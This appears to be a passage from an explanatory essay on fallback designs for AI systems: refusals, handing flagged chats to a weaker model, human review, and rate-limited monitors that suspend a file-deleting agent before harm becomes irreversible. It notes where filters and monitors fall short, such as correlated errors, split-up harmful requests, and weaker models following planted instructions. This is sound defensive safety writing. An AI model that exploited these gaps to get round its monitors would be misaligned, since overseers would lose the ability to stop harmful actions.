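The backup is essentially Simplex. A supervisor would suit another of Sha's examples, a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves morphine. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, but the pump has to be safe regardless, and a supervisor could cap the dose. The summary of ISO/IEC's published report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists all three approaches. A more detailed specification is in preparation, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says the specification will include guidance on conventional safety functions for systems that use AI.

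Nobody can write down a safe set of sentences, so systems built on language models often rely on redundancy. Redundancy gives less protection when the models make the same mistakes, which they often do.

*GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, warns that relying on the model's own uncertainty to trigger the backup isn't sufficient, because uncertainty estimates become less reliable on unfamiliar data, where an independent check matters most.

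### What could a language model fall back on?

A chatbot that stops being safe has three obvious fallbacks: refuse, pass the request to a weaker model or pass it to a person.

A refusal is the closest thing to a simple verified controller. It can be a fixed sentence, which engineers can check completely and which can't contain weapon-making instructions. But it can harm someone who needs help. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that a distressed person may take an inadequate response as dismissive and become more anxious. A service for people in crisis needs a better fallback, such as a fixed message with a telephone number that someone answers.

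Switching to a weaker model lets most users continue after a safety monitor interrupts them. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that users whose conversations its weapons filters had interrupted could continue them with Sonnet 4, an earlier model that posed less risk in this area. After a false alarm, the user then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

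The filter can be stricter when false alarms do less harm. With the scores from the earlier threshold example, lowering the threshold from 53.3 to 46.4 would raise the share of harmful requests flagged from 90% to 97.5%, and the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% to 5%. Few companies would refuse 5% of harmless requests, but many might send them to last year's model.

Sha would not call last year's model a simple controller, though, because it still has billions of weights and no specification. It is argued to be safe only because tests found it unable to give much dangerous help. That helps against a user who wants a weapon, but not against every danger. For example, a weaker model may follow planted instructions more readily than a stronger one, so it could be a worse fallback for an agent under attack.

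The conversation may also give the weaker model too much help, since that model can use dangerous material in its prompt, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did. If the stronger model has already written part of a dangerous answer, the gateway should remove that part before handing over the conversation. A comparable ASTM rule lets a recovery function accept only checked data.

A person can judge context that no fixed rule covers, and ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function. A conversation can usually wait for a human decision, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to take over. The main difficulty is the volume of reviews. A service that handles 10 million exchanges a day and flags 0.05% of them would need 250 hours of human work every day if each review took three minutes. A large company could do this, but users would have to accept the delay, and the reviewers would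 read private conversations.

### Why text has no braking distance

Even with a good fallback, the system has to detect when to use it. The braking rule works because the car's state can be measured, physics limits how quickly that state can change, and braking reliably leads back to safety. Text has no usable equivalent of these three properties.

Nobody knows how to measure how far a conversation is from causing harm. A model can also follow a harmless sentence with a dangerous one, so there is no equivalent of the 10-metre limit on how far the car can move between checks. Stopping a conversation is easy, but it can't undo what the user has already read.

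A filter can hold the whole answer until it has checked it, which avoids the need for a braking distance. But this is the method from the sorting example, and it requires a reliable test of the output. A filter can only estimate whether an answer is dangerous, while a program can verify that a list is in order. A user might also combine several harmless answers into something dangerous, perhaps with material the service never sees.

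### Agents whose actions can be undone

Agents come closer to having a recovery region, because designers can choose which actions to permit and how quickly an agent can take them.

Suppose an agent tidies a company's file storage. Deleted files go into a recycle bin that holds 100 gigabytes. A person can restore all of them until the bin is full, when the system starts permanently erasing the oldest ones. Ordinary code limits the agent to deleting 2 gigabytes per second, and a monitor checks the bin every 5 seconds. The agent can delete at most 10 gigabytes between checks, so the monitor must suspend it if the bin holds 90 gigabytes or more at any check.

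This is like the braking example, except that the speed limit is set by code instead of physics. The monitor doesn't have to understand why the agent is deleting anything, and the fallback, which stops deletions and restores the files, needs no AI. Engineers could test the monitor and the fallback completely, and replacing the model wouldn't change the calculation. Parallax's saved copies of files serve a similar purpose.

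The limits have to cover every route to the files. If the agent can also empty the bin or overwrite a file without saving the old version, the calculation is wrong. Restoring a file also doesn't always undo the harm, since a payroll program that needed the file at noon may already have failed.

Designers can extend the approach to other actions. A mail system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a bank can delay an agent's payments and cap their daily total at a sum the company could afford to lose. The delays make the agent slower, and someone or something still has to notice a mistake before the message or payment goes out.

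Secrets are the hardest case. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, the company can't recall it. Such an action has no recovery region, so the check has to come before it, and the agent is safer if it never has access to both the list and an outside connection.
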